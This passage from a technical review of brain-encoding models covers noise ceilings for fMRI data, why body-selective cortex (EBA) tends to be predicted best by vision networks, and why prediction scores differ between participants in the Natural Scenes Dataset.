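| 0.2 | 4% | 11% | 32% | 0.33 |
| 0.43 | 16% | 36% | 69% | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 39% | 66% | 88% | 0.81 |

The middle row is close to a typical voxel. With the b3 response estimates, Allen and colleagues report a ceiling of 36 percent in visual cortex, which is the median voxel's ceiling in each person, averaged over people. A raw correlation of 0.45 in such a voxel is three quarters of the highest possible correlation.

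Even this typical value depends on the choice of voxels. In a comparison with BOLD5000, an earlier fMRI dataset, Allen and colleagues give a median s of 0.260 for NSD, which gives a ceiling of only 17 percent for three showings. That comparison used four of the eight people and mapped the region onto each brain from a standard template, which probably brought in many less reliable voxels.

The column for twelve showings matters for THINGS, the dataset of object photographs, because Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data*, showed 100 test images 12 times each. A THINGS ceiling therefore reflects a different amount of averaging than an NSD ceiling. They publish ceilings for several numbers of averaged trials, so users can pick the one that fits their analysis.

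### The older split-half method

Many laboratories estimate the ceiling by splitting the showings of each image into two equal groups, averaging within each group, and correlating the two sets of averages across images. If the correlation is h, a model can explain at most a fraction 2h/(1 + h) of the variance in the average over all showings, and the highest possible r is the square root of that fraction. The method goes back to the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown, who in 1910 were studying the reliability of mental tests.

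*Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* reports that this estimate is biased and can behave badly when h is near zero or negative. The author's laboratory used the estimate on neuron recordings with hundreds of images and about 50 repeats of each. The variance method suits NSD better because NSD has at most three showings of each image, which don't divide into equal halves, and many of its voxels are unreliable.

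The two methods agree in a simple case. The correlation between two single showings equals the single-showing ceiling on explained variance, which is 0.39 for a voxel with s = 0.8. A perfect model would correlate with one showing at √0.39, or 0.62, which is higher because the model's predictions contain no noise, while a repeat scan does. A model's correlation can therefore exceed the test-retest correlation without any error.

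### Images shown once, twice or three times

Four of the eight NSD participants stopped early, so they saw some images only once or twice. Yu and colleagues handle this by averaging the noise over images. If a person saw A images three times, B images twice and C images once, the term 1/n becomes

N = (A/3 + B/2 + C) / (A + B + C)

and the ceiling is S²/(S² + N). With B and C at zero, N is 1/3, and the formula reduces to the one that Allen and colleagues give for three showings.

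The match holds only if S² stands for s², the ratio of signal variance to noise variance, but Yu and colleagues describe S² as the signal variance. Taking that literally and using the 0.39 from the worked example would give a ceiling of 54 percent instead of 66, and every score divided by it would be too high.

Subjects 4 and 8 did not complete all their sessions. From the totals that Allen and colleagues report, each saw roughly 5,400 images three times, 2,400 twice and 1,400 once, which makes N about 0.48. A voxel with s = 0.8 then has a ceiling of 57 percent over all their images, compared with 66 percent for an equally noisy voxel in someone who finished.

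The number of times each person saw an image also depends on the test set. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* uses the 872 shared images that all eight people saw at least once, while a study restricted to the 515 that everyone saw three times can use n = 3 throughout. The larger set has lower and more uneven noise ceilings.

### Sixty percent of the ceiling

For a voxel with r = 0.45 and a noise ceiling of 0.55 in variance units, the squared correlation is 0.20, which is 37 percent of the ceiling. In correlation units, the ceiling is √0.55 = 0.74, and 0.45 is 61 percent of that. The 61 percent is the square root of the 37 percent. Dividing 0.45 by 0.55 gives 82 percent, which is meaningless because it mixes the two units.

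Yu and colleagues report that the median model reaches roughly 60 percent of the ceiling in high-level areas such as EBA. Their score and ceiling are both shares of variance, so this is about 77 percent in correlation units. A model that reached 60 percent in correlation units would explain only 36 percent of the explainable variance.

Two scores can seem to disagree mostly because they are in different units. With ridge regression on DINOv2 features, Adeli and colleagues report scores of 0.56, 0.52, 0.50 and 0.37 for their four people, an average of 0.49 in variance units. Gokce and colleagues' ridge score for NSD is 0.69 in correlation units. The square root of 0.49 is 0.70, so most of the gap between the two scores comes from the units. The close match is partly luck, since the studies differ in people, voxels, test images and choice of layer, and the square root of an average is only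 roughly the average of the square roots.

Gokce and colleagues list an average noise ceiling of 0.552 for NSD, in a table that doesn't specify whether this is a share of variance or a correlation. If it is a share of variance, the highest possible r is about 0.74, and a normalized score of 0.69 implies a raw correlation of roughly 0.51. If it is a correlation, the same score implies a raw correlation of roughly 0.38. Allen and colleagues' typical ceiling, 0.36 in variance or 0.60 in correlation, doesn't settle which it is, because it covers a different selection of voxels.

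In one paper, Allen and colleagues report some ceilings as percentages of variance for three averaged showings and others as correlations for a single showing. The voxel with s = 0.8 would have a ceiling of 66 percent in the first form and 0.62 in the second. These values look similar but measure different things.

### From voxels to a regional average

A region may contain thousands of voxels, and researchers have to reduce their scores to one number. Suppose a region has just three.

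| Voxel | Ceiling | r² | r² divided by ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 40% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 80% |

The three ratios have a mean of 57 percent and a median of 50 percent. Dividing the average r² by the average ceiling gives 48 percent. If we drop voxel 3 because its ceiling is below 10 percent, the mean of the ratios falls to 45 percent. All four are legitimate summaries of the same predictions, and the spread between them is larger than many published differences between models.

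Dividing r² by the noise ceiling gives unreliable scores in voxels where the ceiling is very low. Even a useless model gets an r² slightly above zero by chance, about 0.001 on average with 1,000 test images. That adds 0.2 percentage points to the score in a voxel with a ceiling of 0.50, but 20 points in one with a ceiling of 0.005. The estimate of the ceiling is also uncertain, and an error that hardly matters at 0.50 can double or halve the score at 0.005. Some scores can exceed 100 percent.

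Averaging r divided by the square root of the ceiling is safer in one respect than averaging squared correlations. Chance correlations are as often negative as positive, so they largely cancel, whereas their squares are never negative and add up. With R², a slightly negative value divided by a tiny ceiling becomes a very negative score, which can instead lower the whole region's mean.

Gokce and colleagues therefore keep only voxels with a noise ceiling of at least 10 percent, inside the part of the back of the brain that responds reliably to the NSD images. A voxel that just reaches 10 percent with one showing of each image reaches 25 percent with three, so the same threshold can select quite different voxels depending on the number of showings. Researchers can safely select voxels by their ceiling because it doesn't depend on any model. Selecting the voxels that a model predicts best on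 the test images would inflate its score.

A threshold also limits the average to the reliable part of each region. That part may be most of one region and a small fraction of another, which affects any ranking of regions.

The average over regions raises a similar question because it weights voxels unequally. Gokce and colleagues' 28 NSD regions include small ones, such as EBA, and larger ones that contain them, up to the whole visually responsive area. A voxel in EBA therefore counts at least twice, while a voxel outside the named small regions counts less often. Averaging over voxels would count each one once.

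### What the ceiling leaves out

Dividing by the ceiling corrects only for noise in the test responses. Noisier training responses give the readout worse weights, which lowers the score even after the division. Some of the difference between people's normalized scores can therefore come from noise in their training responses rather than from how well the network matches their brains.

Allen and colleagues roughly measure the amount of usable data by multiplying the number of trials by s². They call the result "equivalent trials", where one unit equals a single trial in which the signal varies as much as the noise (s = 1). With the s of 0.260 from their comparison, NSD's 213,000 trials come to about 14,400 equivalent trials. BOLD5000, with 18,870 trials and an s of 0.187, comes to 660. Because s is squared, halving it reduces the total as much as discarding three quarters of the trials. The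 measure counts a repeated image the same as a new one, which is only approximately right for fitting a readout.

The ceiling also rests on the assumption that the image alone determines the signal. In NSD, memory of earlier showings affects the responses too, and the calculation counts that effect as noise. A model that also knew which pictures the person had already seen could therefore, in principle, score above the ceiling. (A brain-to-brain score, which uses other people's responses as the predictor, is a different kind of limit.)

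*How to estimate noise ceilings for computational models of visual cortex* points out that the usual ceilings ignore the reliability of the models themselves. Two copies of a network trained from different random starting weights learn somewhat different features, and their brain scores can differ too. A small gap between two backbones' scores may therefore reflect only differences between training runs.

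### What a paper has to state

For readers to compare a score with one from another study, the paper has to state:

- whether the score is r, r² or R², and whether it is raw or divided by a ceiling
- whether the ceiling is in variance or correlation units, and how many showings it assumes
- which response estimates (b1, b2 or b3) the model predicts
- which images and people the test covers, and how many images the readout was fitted on
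- which voxels count, including any threshold on the ceiling
- how it combines voxels, regions and people, and whether it divides by the ceiling before or after averaging
- the raw score and the average ceiling next to the normalized score, so that readers can convert one into the other

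## Finding which regions are predicted best

When researchers score how well a network predicts each region, EBA often scores highest. Yu and colleagues report this most clearly, although they mainly wanted to know whether vision networks that resemble one another also resemble the brain. To find out, they scored 91 networks with one fixed procedure, and they also compared regions.

### EBA against the place regions

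For each network, Yu and colleagues computed one set of features per photograph and reduced it to 300 principal components. They fitted a ridge regression for each voxel on 80 percent of the images and measured R² on the other 20 percent. For each region, they compared the median R² over the networks with the noise ceiling. In EBA and FBA, the two body regions, the median was roughly 60 percent of the ceiling. They also mapped one network's scores in all eight NSD participants. The cortex around EBA stood out in each participant, though the scores differed in size.

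Hardly any of these networks are transformers. The list has 60 ConvNeXts, which are convolutional networks with some design features borrowed from transformers. It also has 20 ResNets (an older convolutional design), eight ResMLPs (which use neither convolution nor attention) and only three ViTs, all trained as masked autoencoders. The figure of 60 percent is therefore mostly a result about convolutional networks. For the networks other than the ConvNeXts, the published scores look like this:

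| Networks | R² in EBA | R² in OPA | R² in PPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, base size | 0.217 | 0.151 | 0.163 |
| ViT, large size | 0.227 | 0.155 | 0.165 |
| ViT, huge size | 0.220 | 0.154 | 0.164 |
| 20 ResNets | 0.199–0.225 | 0.118–0.142 | 0.135–0.160 |
| 8 ResMLPs | 0.170–0.228 | 0.096–0.148 | 0.108–0.161 |

The three ViTs' scores in EBA differ by at most 0.01, while scores in EBA are 0.05 to 0.07 higher than in the two place regions. All 31 networks predict EBA best, then PPA, then OPA. These networks differ a good deal in architecture and training, so the order probably comes from something they share, such as the brain recordings, the photographs or the fitting procedure.

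EBA's lead is hard to interpret because these are raw scores. Its R² of 0.22 is 60 percent of the ceiling, which implies a ceiling of about 0.37. If the ceiling in OPA were 0.25, its R² of 0.15 would also be 60 percent of the ceiling, and the networks would predict the two regions equally well relative to their ceilings.

### What other maps show

In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) mapped how well DINOv3, a true vision transformer, predicts cortical activity in the same eight people. They predicted the raw fMRI signal 5.5 seconds after each image appeared, rather than response estimates. The correlation at the best-predicted point on the cortex was 0.45, averaged over people. It was 0.34 in MT, on the outer side of the brain, and 0.28 in VMV2, on the underside. None of these figures is divided by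 a noise ceiling.

Their area names match those of the Human Connectome Project's atlas, which divides each hemisphere into 180 areas. The atlas has no area called EBA. MT responds to motion, and body-selective cortex surrounds and partly overlaps it. VMV2 belongs to a strip of cortex that overlaps the place region PPA. The gap between MT and VMV2 is therefore in the same direction as the gap between EBA and PPA, but 0.34 isn't a score for EBA, because a score for MT includes voxels that respond more to movement than to bodies and excludes body-selective voxels outside MT.

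In *Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization*, Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2025) used the same atlas but a different measure, representational similarity analysis, which fits no weights. For each area, they computed how much the response patterns differed between every pair of images. They did the same with the activations in each layer of a network, then correlated the two lists of differences. A high correlation means images with similar activations in that layer also tend to produce similar responses in that area.

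A comparison of 17 ViTs with all eight NSD participants found strong matches in three clusters of areas. The first was early visual cortex, from V1 to V4. The second was on the underside of the brain, around the place regions, and the third was on the outer side, where it included MT and its neighbours, close to body-responsive cortex. The paper describes two routes out of early visual cortex, one towards the place regions and one towards the lateral cluster. When people were compared with one another instead of with networks, agreement was strongest in early visual cortex.

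Early areas are also predicted well in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025). Its model predicts responses to film clips using features from layers throughout Inception V3, a convolutional network. After correction for the noise ceiling, accuracy was high in V1, V2, V3, OFA, FFA and EBA, and slightly lower in the place regions.

In Adeli and colleagues' results for DINOv2, which regions are predicted best relative to the noise ceiling depends on the readout. Region queries do relatively better in category regions, while vertex queries and a mix of layers do relatively better in early visual areas. Changing the readout could therefore change whether V1 or EBA ranks higher, even with the same backbone and scans.

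Across these studies, body-responsive cortex on the outer side of the brain is reliably among the best-predicted regions for photographs of everyday scenes, and it is usually predicted better than the place regions. Its advantage over early visual cortex is much less reliable and tends to shrink or vanish when the features come from more than one model layer.

### Early layers for V1, late layers for EBA

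That dependence on layers may come from how a ViT's patch tokens change with depth. After a few layers, a token still mostly describes its own patch, including the local detail that V1 responds to. By the last layers, it has taken in information from much of the rest of the image, and training has favoured features that help with the network's task. An EBA voxel responds to bodies over a much larger part of the scene than a V1 voxel does, regardless of clothing, so features from late layers should suit it better.

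Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla found that the match with early visual cortex peaked in the shallowest layers and then declined, while the match with the lateral cluster rose steadily and peaked in the deepest layers. The cluster around the place regions matched early and late layers alike. Adeli and colleagues also found that later layers of DINOv2 predicted higher visual areas best.

Raugel and colleagues fitted a separate model to each of 22 layers of DINOv3 and noted which layer best predicted each part of the cortex. They then measured the straight-line distance of each part from V1 in a standard brain template. Deeper layers tended to best predict parts farther from V1, with a correlation of 0.38, so distance accounts for about 14 percent of the variation in the best layer. An untrained DINOv3 gave a negative correlation, which suggests that this pattern comes from training and not from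 the architecture alone.

Straight-line distance from V1 is a poor measure of a region's place in the visual hierarchy, as Raugel and colleagues acknowledge. Two areas can be equally far from V1 and have quite different functions. The regions in their study also extend to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, so the correlation partly reflects a contrast between back and front. It does little to show whether EBA comes later than V4 in the hierarchy.

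Their test with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields many times a second, doesn't use distance. Four people looked at photographs of objects, and later layers of DINOv3 best predicted later parts of the response. The correlation was far higher here, though the paper gives it as 0.96 in the text and 0.84 in a figure caption. Timing is better evidence than distance for a shared order, but MEG can't easily locate a response in a region as small as EBA.

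### Does EBA just have a cleaner signal?

Voxels with reliable responses are easier to predict, and Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla found that areas with more reliable signals showed stronger agreement between people. If EBA is one of the more reliable regions, its raw scores will be high with any reasonable network.

The way researchers pick voxels can add to this advantage. In *Aligning Machines and Minds*, Yin, Jiang and colleagues compared seven high-level regions in the four people who finished NSD, using a ResNet that they also trained to write captions. EBA had by far the lowest prediction error. But for each person, they kept only as many voxels per region as that person's smallest region had (316 to 441), choosing those that responded most consistently to repeated images. EBA has 2,971 to 4,587 voxels, so only its most consistent ones were kept, while the small face region OFA kept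 nearly all of its voxels.

The table sets the error beside the share of voxels kept, worked out from their voxel counts and averaged over the four people. (OWFA and VWFA are word-selective regions.)

| Region | Share of voxels kept | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| EBA | 11% | 0.501 |
| OPA | 29% | 0.749 |
| FBA | 45% | 0.769 |
| VWFA | 50% | 0.777 |
| FFA | 52% | 0.764 |
| OWFA | 78% | 0.920 |
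| OFA | 89% | 0.875 |

The two columns mostly rise together, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Selection probably doesn't explain everything, because the error barely changes between 29 and 52 percent and then drops sharply for EBA. But we can't tell from these figures how EBA would rank if selection had been equally strict in every region.

The standard correction is to divide by the noise ceiling, and the 60 percent that Yu and colleagues report for EBA and FBA already includes it. Reliability therefore can't explain all of their lead. It can still explain part of it, because more reliable regions also provide cleaner training data, which the ceiling doesn't correct for.

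### Photographs full of people

The score also depends on how much the test images vary in whatever a region responds to. In a hypothetical example, a voxel's response rises by 1 when a photograph contains a person. Subtler features, such as posture, add a variance of 0.1, and noise adds 0.3. If a share q of the photographs contains people, a model that detects people perfectly but captures nothing else explains a variance of q(1 − q).

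| Photographs with people | Noise ceiling | Model's R² | R² divided by ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.52 | 0.36 | 69% |
| 5% | 0.33 | 0.11 | 32% |

Both rows use the same voxel and model. A set of photographs with many people in it raises the raw score, the ceiling and the score divided by the ceiling. A ranking of regions can therefore depend on the choice of photographs even after dividing by the ceiling.

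NSD is close to the top row. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla found people or animals in 65.3 percent of the images they analysed. They measured agreement between participants separately for images with and without people or animals. In the lateral cluster, agreement persisted for the images with people or animals but fell sharply for the rest.

They also looked for the main dimension along which the participants' responses agreed in each cluster. In the lateral cluster, this dimension separated images with people or animals from images without them, and removing it cut the agreement between participants by 30.4 percent. Removing the main dimension cut agreement by 8.0 percent in the early visual cluster and by 3.7 percent in the cluster around the place regions.

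These figures measure agreement between people, not how well a network predicts brain responses. But a simple curve relating the two accounted for 94 percent of the variation between cortical areas.

Results from other datasets are consistent with this. Both the lateral cluster and the one around the place regions reappeared in BOLD5000, which also uses everyday scenes. In THINGS, where each photograph centres on one object, neither cluster stood out, and the match with ViTs was concentrated in early and ventral visual cortex. The pictures may not be the only cause of this difference, because THINGS also showed its images for only half a second, gave participants a different task and has only three participants. The split within NSD is better evidence because the people, scanner and task stay the same.

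Of the explanations that don't depend on how similar the network is to the brain, this one has the most direct support. It fits the lead over both the place regions and V1, but none of these studies measured how far a network's score in EBA drops when the images contain no people.

### Networks that have seen many people

Raugel and colleagues trained three otherwise identical DINOv3 networks on 10 million images each, one on ordinary photographs, one on satellite images, and one on microscope images of cells. The ordinary photographs gave the best scores across most regions, including V1 and part of the prefrontal cortex. That looks like a general benefit of familiar kinds of images rather than one specific to bodies, although networks trained on ordinary photographs may also have an advantage because so many of those pictures include people.

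The comparison also changes too much at once to isolate people. Satellite and cell images lack people, but they also lack furniture, trees, animals and an ordinary viewpoint. (The "human-centric" photographs include street views and the object pictures of ImageNet, so the name refers to how people see the world and not to people as a subject.)

In Yu and colleagues' scores, ResNets trained only to name ImageNet's thousand categories predict EBA about as well as ResNets first trained on far larger collections of web photographs. ImageNet has very few categories of people, although people appear in the background of many of its pictures. A network evidently doesn't need labels for people to predict EBA well, but it is an open question whether it needs to see people in its training images.

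### A late or pooled summary of the image

Predicting every region from the same late-layer features puts early visual areas at a disadvantage, especially when those features are a single summary of the whole image.

Yu and colleagues never name the layer their features come from. They describe an "embedding" for each image, which usually means the network's final output before classification, averaged over positions. Their choice of 300 components fits this reading, because it is just below the length of the shortest final vector in the set, the 320 channels of the smallest ConvNeXt. If they had used all the positions in an earlier layer, each image would have had many thousands of features, and they would have had no reason to choose so few components.

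The final pooled vector is therefore the likely source, and any gap between EBA and V1 in their results is hard to trust. The other maps support this suspicion. Early visual cortex was among the best-predicted areas when Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla chose the best layer for each area, and V1 to V3 were predicted well when the features came from layers throughout Inception V3.

The choice of layer explains less about the place regions, which are also high-level areas, but it may still matter there. If the cluster around PPA matches both early and late layers, a model limited to the last layer misses part of what it could predict. These regions also respond to the layout of a scene, the kind of information that averaging over positions removes. Choosing a layer for each region, as Gokce and colleagues do, would fix the problem of relying on the last layer.

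### A real similarity

If EBA still came first after careful controls removed all of these advantages, the networks would represent bodies somewhat as EBA does. Some evidence suggests that they do, but the resemblance it shows is coarse.

Luo, Yeung and colleagues (2024), in *Brain Mapping with Dense Features*, fitted linear models to the image summaries of three ViTs: CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which like CLIP learns from images paired with text. All three reached similar R². They then applied the fitted weights to each patch of an image separately, to find which parts of the picture raised the prediction. For the 100 test images that activated the body regions most strongly, they compared the resulting CLIP maps with CLIP's own maps for faces, places, bodies, words and food. Depending on the person, the closest match was bodies for 41 to 55 percent of the images and food for 23 to 40 percent.

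In the model by Adeli and colleagues, attention for EBA went almost entirely to faces and bodies in subject 1 but was more mixed in some of the other subjects. Faces and bodies made up 97 percent of the most-attended pixels in subject 2, but 66 percent in subject 5 and 48 percent in subject 7, where another 38 percent were background.

Much of what the models predict in high-level areas can also be predicted from captions alone. Adeli and colleagues used a program to write a short caption for each photograph, converted the captions into features with the language model BERT, and fitted their attention readout to those features. For subject 2, the captions explained 0.27 of the explainable variance, compared with 0.56 for DINOv2, and they predicted only high-level areas. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla found that language models given captions matched the lateral cluster better than vision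 models did. Captions usually mention the people in a picture but rarely describe details such as the angle of an elbow, so the shared information may be largely about what is present and much less about the form of the body.

A high encoding score for EBA also doesn't show that the network contains a close equivalent of it. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes Topo-Omni, a network whose units lie on a sheet like the surface of the cortex. A localiser contrasting body parts with objects found a patch of units that preferred bodies. But the patch responded almost as strongly to faces, and its responses across all the categories did not significantly match those of human EBA (r = 0.38, p = 0.29). An encoding model could still predict EBA from such a network, because the regression can combine many units whose individual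 responses differ from EBA's.

Gokce and colleagues trained the backbone itself on brain responses. Responses from higher visual areas improved the match with the brain more than responses from early areas did. This may mean that ordinary training leaves more to learn about the higher areas, even though models already predict them well. But the researchers applied each region's training signal at the layer assigned to that region, so signals from higher areas could change more of the network, which may also explain the difference.

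### A comparison that could separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts a different result if one part of the analysis changes while the rest (people, backbone, number of training images) stays fixed.

| If EBA leads because of... | Change this | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| a cleaner signal | Use equal numbers of voxels per region, matched for noise ceiling | The lead shrinks |
| photographs full of people | Score test images with and without people separately | The lead disappears for images without people |
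| people in the training pictures | Train the same network on as many photographs, with people removed | EBA's score falls more than other regions' scores |
| late or pooled features | Keep every patch token and choose a layer for each region on the training images | V1 to V3 catch up |
| a shared representation of bodies | Add a rival model that knows only the position and size of each person in the image | The network still clearly beats the rival in EBA, even when every test image contains people |

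The rival model in the last row matters most for the claim people usually want to make. If the outlines of the people in a photograph predict EBA as well as DINOv2 does, then DINOv2's advantage in EBA is only that it finds people, which any good object detector can do.

Most of this needs no new scanning, because the outlines of people in the NSD photographs and the reliability of every voxel are already public. Only the third row requires training a new network. For a fair test, the photographs of people would have to be replaced with other everyday scenes, not satellite images.

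## Measuring how much the score differs between people

The same network can predict one person's visual cortex much better than another's. Adeli and colleagues used ridge regression on DINOv2 features and accounted for 56 percent of the explainable variance in subject 1, 52 percent in subject 2, 50 percent in subject 5 and 37 percent in subject 7. All four finished every NSD session, and the fitting procedure was the same for each.

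These scores average 0.49, with a standard deviation of 0.08. The standard deviation is the square root of the sum of squared distances from the average divided by three, which is one less than the number of people. Replacing DINOv2, a recent vision transformer, with ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, lowers the average by 0.035, less than half the standard deviation between people.

### Who comes first depends on the readout

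The table shows the same four people's scores with different backbones, readouts and numbers of training images. Each score is a share of explainable variance.

| Backbone and readout | Subject 1 | Subject 2 | Subject 5 | Subject 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, ridge regression | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| CLIP, ridge regression | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-50, ridge regression | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
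| DINOv2, CLS token only | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| DINOv2, region attention, 550 images | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| DINOv2, region attention, 8,800 images | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

Subject 7 has the lowest score in every row, but the order of the other three subjects varies. Subject 5 scores much higher than the others with the CLS token. Switching from the CLS token to ridge regression on all the tokens raises subject 1's score by 0.18 and subject 5's by only 0.05. The CLS token predicts early visual cortex badly, so this difference could arise if early visual cortex contributes more to subject 1's score than to subject 5's, but an average over the whole visual cortex isn't enough to confirm that.

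The ranking of subjects also depends on the amount of training data. Subject 1 scores lower than subjects 2 and 5 with 550 training images but higher with 8,800. The extra images raise the score by 0.19 for subject 1, 0.11 for subjects 2 and 5, and 0.08 for subject 7. Subject 1 is therefore the best-predicted person only for some readouts and some amounts of data.

Differences between people can also make comparisons between networks misleading. If one laboratory tested DINOv2 on subjects 5 and 7 and another tested ResNet-50 on subjects 1 and 2, both with ridge regression, ResNet-50 would look better, averaging 0.485 against 0.435 for DINOv2. Yet DINOv2 scores at least as high as ResNet-50 in each of the four people.

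Comparing the networks within each person removes most of the variation between people. DINOv2's lead over ResNet-50 is 0.07, 0.04, 0.03 and 0 in the four people. The standard deviation of these leads is 0.03, much less than the 0.08 for the scores themselves. Some effects are visible only in this kind of comparison. Gokce and colleagues trained a small ViT further on brain recordings, and its average score rose from 0.529 to 0.535 in correlation units. In the same units, the standard deviation across the four people in Adeli and colleagues' study is about 0.06, ten times that gain.

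### All eight participants

Adeli and colleagues left out the four people who stopped early. Wasserman, Beliy and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Brain-to-Brain Transformation with No Shared Data*, fitted a model to each of the eight people, with the convolutional network VGG19 as the backbone. They predicted the 10,000 voxels with the highest signal-to-noise ratio in each person and trained every model on the same number of images. Their scores are raw correlations.

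| Subject | Sessions completed | Score with 100 images | Score with 7,100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 32 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 30 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 40 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 32 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| 7 | 40 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 30 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

With 7,100 images, the standard deviation is 0.07. The eight people rank in almost the same order with 100 images as with 7,100, unlike in Adeli and colleagues' results.

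In Yu and colleagues' maps of all eight people, scores are highest for subjects 5 and 6 and lowest for subjects 7 and 8. Wasserman and colleagues' results agree for subjects 5, 7 and 8, but subject 6 is in the middle of their table. Yu and colleagues probably used a single pooled vector for each image, which resembles the CLS token, and subject 5 also has the highest score in Adeli and colleagues' results with the CLS token.

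The eight people differ more in how high their scores are than in where the high scores lie, since the cortex around EBA stands out in every map. In each person, networks that classify ImageNet pictures better also tend to predict EBA better. A person with a low overall score can therefore still be useful for comparing regions or networks.

Following one person across papers requires checking the subject numbers. *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex* renumbers its four subjects, so its P3 is NSD subject 5 and its P4 is subject 7.

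### Noise, head motion and attention

A low score can come from noisy data, caused by head motion, wandering attention or a weak signal. The first check is to normalize each person's score by dividing it by the noise ceiling. If two people's raw scores differ but their normalized scores don't, noise in the test data explains the difference. Adeli and colleagues' scores are already normalized, so the spread of 0.08 remains after this correction.

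The ceiling doesn't correct for noise in the training responses, and a simple case shows how large that effect can be. Suppose that a network's p features could predict a voxel's signal perfectly, that the features vary independently of one another, and that a researcher fits the weights by ordinary least squares on n images. Noise makes the fitted weights slightly wrong, and the score after division by the ceiling comes to about

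score = 1 / (1 + p / ((n − p − 1) · R))

where R is the variance of the signal divided by the variance of the noise in the training responses. With three showings of each image, R is three times s², the square of the signal-to-noise ratio.

If a network matched two people's brains perfectly, their normalized scores could still differ. With 1,000 features and 9,000 images, a person whose voxels have an s of 0.43 would score 0.82, and a person whose voxels have an s of 0.30 would score 0.68. Ridge regression would narrow this 0.14 gap but not close it.

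Making the training data equally noisy for both people tests for this. In the example, using only one or two of the cleaner person's three showings of each image would bring the two training sets to about the same quality. If the gap between the two people then disappears, training noise caused it.

Adeli and colleagues' results suggest that training noise doesn't fully explain subject 7's score. Extra images should raise scores by a larger percentage when the data are noisier. But when the number of training images doubled from 4,400 to 8,800, subject 7's score rose by about 5 percent, compared with 7 percent for subject 1 and 4 percent for subjects 2 and 5. These percentages are rough because the published scores have only two decimals.

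Wasserman and colleagues have more direct evidence that noise matters. They used NSD participants' data to improve models of people from an older, noisier dataset. The higher an NSD participant's signal-to-noise ratio, the more accurate the improved model was, with a correlation of 0.85 for one person in the older dataset. This correlation covers only seven NSD participants, because the researchers excluded the eighth as an outlier whose data quality and encoding score didn't match. Noise evidently explains much of the difference between people, but not the excluded participant's score.

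Head motion is the easiest of these causes to control directly. Hebart and colleagues had the THINGS participants wear custom-made head casts, and average movement from one scan to the next stayed below 0.2 mm in every run. Differences between people who wear such casts must come mostly from something else. In NSD, attention can be checked only indirectly, through the button press on every trial. A researcher could fit and test a person's model separately on sessions with good and poor memory performance to show how much lapses in attention lower that person's score.

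### Unfinished sessions

Missing sessions don't fully explain why scores differ between people. Subjects 3, 4, 6 and 8 stopped early, and all four score below 0.40 in Wasserman and colleagues' table. But subject 7 finished all 40 sessions and scores below subjects 3, 4 and 6, and Yu and colleagues found subject 6 among the best predicted. Missing sessions also can't explain the spread in Adeli and colleagues' results, because all four of their subjects finished.

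Wasserman and colleagues equalized the number of images but not the number of trials, so the averaged responses of people who stopped early are noisier. A stricter comparison would use each person's first 30 sessions (22,500 trials) and test on the 515 images that all eight people saw three times.

That test set would also remove a difference that remains in Adeli and colleagues' results, where the test images mostly differed from person to person. This probably adds little to the spread, because all the images come from the same collection, but only shared images can rule out an effect.

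### Regions that differ in size, place or presence

People's category-selective regions differ in size. Among the four people who finished NSD, the largest EBA has about one and a half times as many voxels as the smallest. Some people lack a region, or the localiser fails to find it. Adeli and colleagues list 24 regions per hemisphere, but they report each person's results separately because not every person has all of them.

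An average over regions can cover different tissue in different people. Suppose two people have identical scores in every region they share, but one also has a small face region near the front of the temporal lobe that models predict badly. That person's average will be lower because of the extra region. To avoid this, researchers can compare people region by region or use only the regions that everyone has.

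The position of a region also varies between people. If a researcher outlines EBA once on a standard brain and uses that outline for everyone, it may cover body-selective cortex in one person and partly miss it in another, who then gets a lower score for EBA. Defining the regions in each person with a localiser removes this error.

The problem of position also arises within a region. Wasserman and colleagues predicted one person's responses from another's, once by matching points on the two brains anatomically and once with a mapping learned from the responses. The learned mapping predicted responses up to 75 percent better, even when they trained it on only 200 images. This suggests that points in the same anatomical place on different brains often respond differently, though part of the gain may come from the learned mapping averaging out noise by combining many voxels.

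### Differences in what a region responds to

A difference that remains after these checks may be real. For example, one person's EBA might respond mainly to hands and another's to whole figures, and a network may represent one of these better than the other.

Repeated sessions can show whether a difference between people is stable. A researcher would fit one model to the first half of a person's sessions and another to the second half, then compare their predictions for the same new images. If the predictions from one person's two models are much more similar to each other than to those from other people's models, the difference is stable over months. Stability doesn't prove that the difference comes from the neurons, because a weak signal in one part of the cortex could be equally stable.

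The comparison with the same person matters because brain responses change over time. *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time* found gradual change in V1 over the months of NSD scanning, with similar results for the b2 and b3 response estimates. This drift somewhat reduces the accuracy of a model fitted to early sessions and tested on the last ones, as in Adeli and colleagues' study, and the loss may differ from person to person.

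People also behave differently in the scanner. Gözükara and colleagues found large differences in score between their 13 film viewers. Their model that follows each viewer's gaze scored higher for people who shifted their gaze more often, with a correlation of 0.81 between number of fixations and score. The correlation was −0.19 and not significant for the model that used features from the whole frame, so the pattern of individual differences depended on the model.

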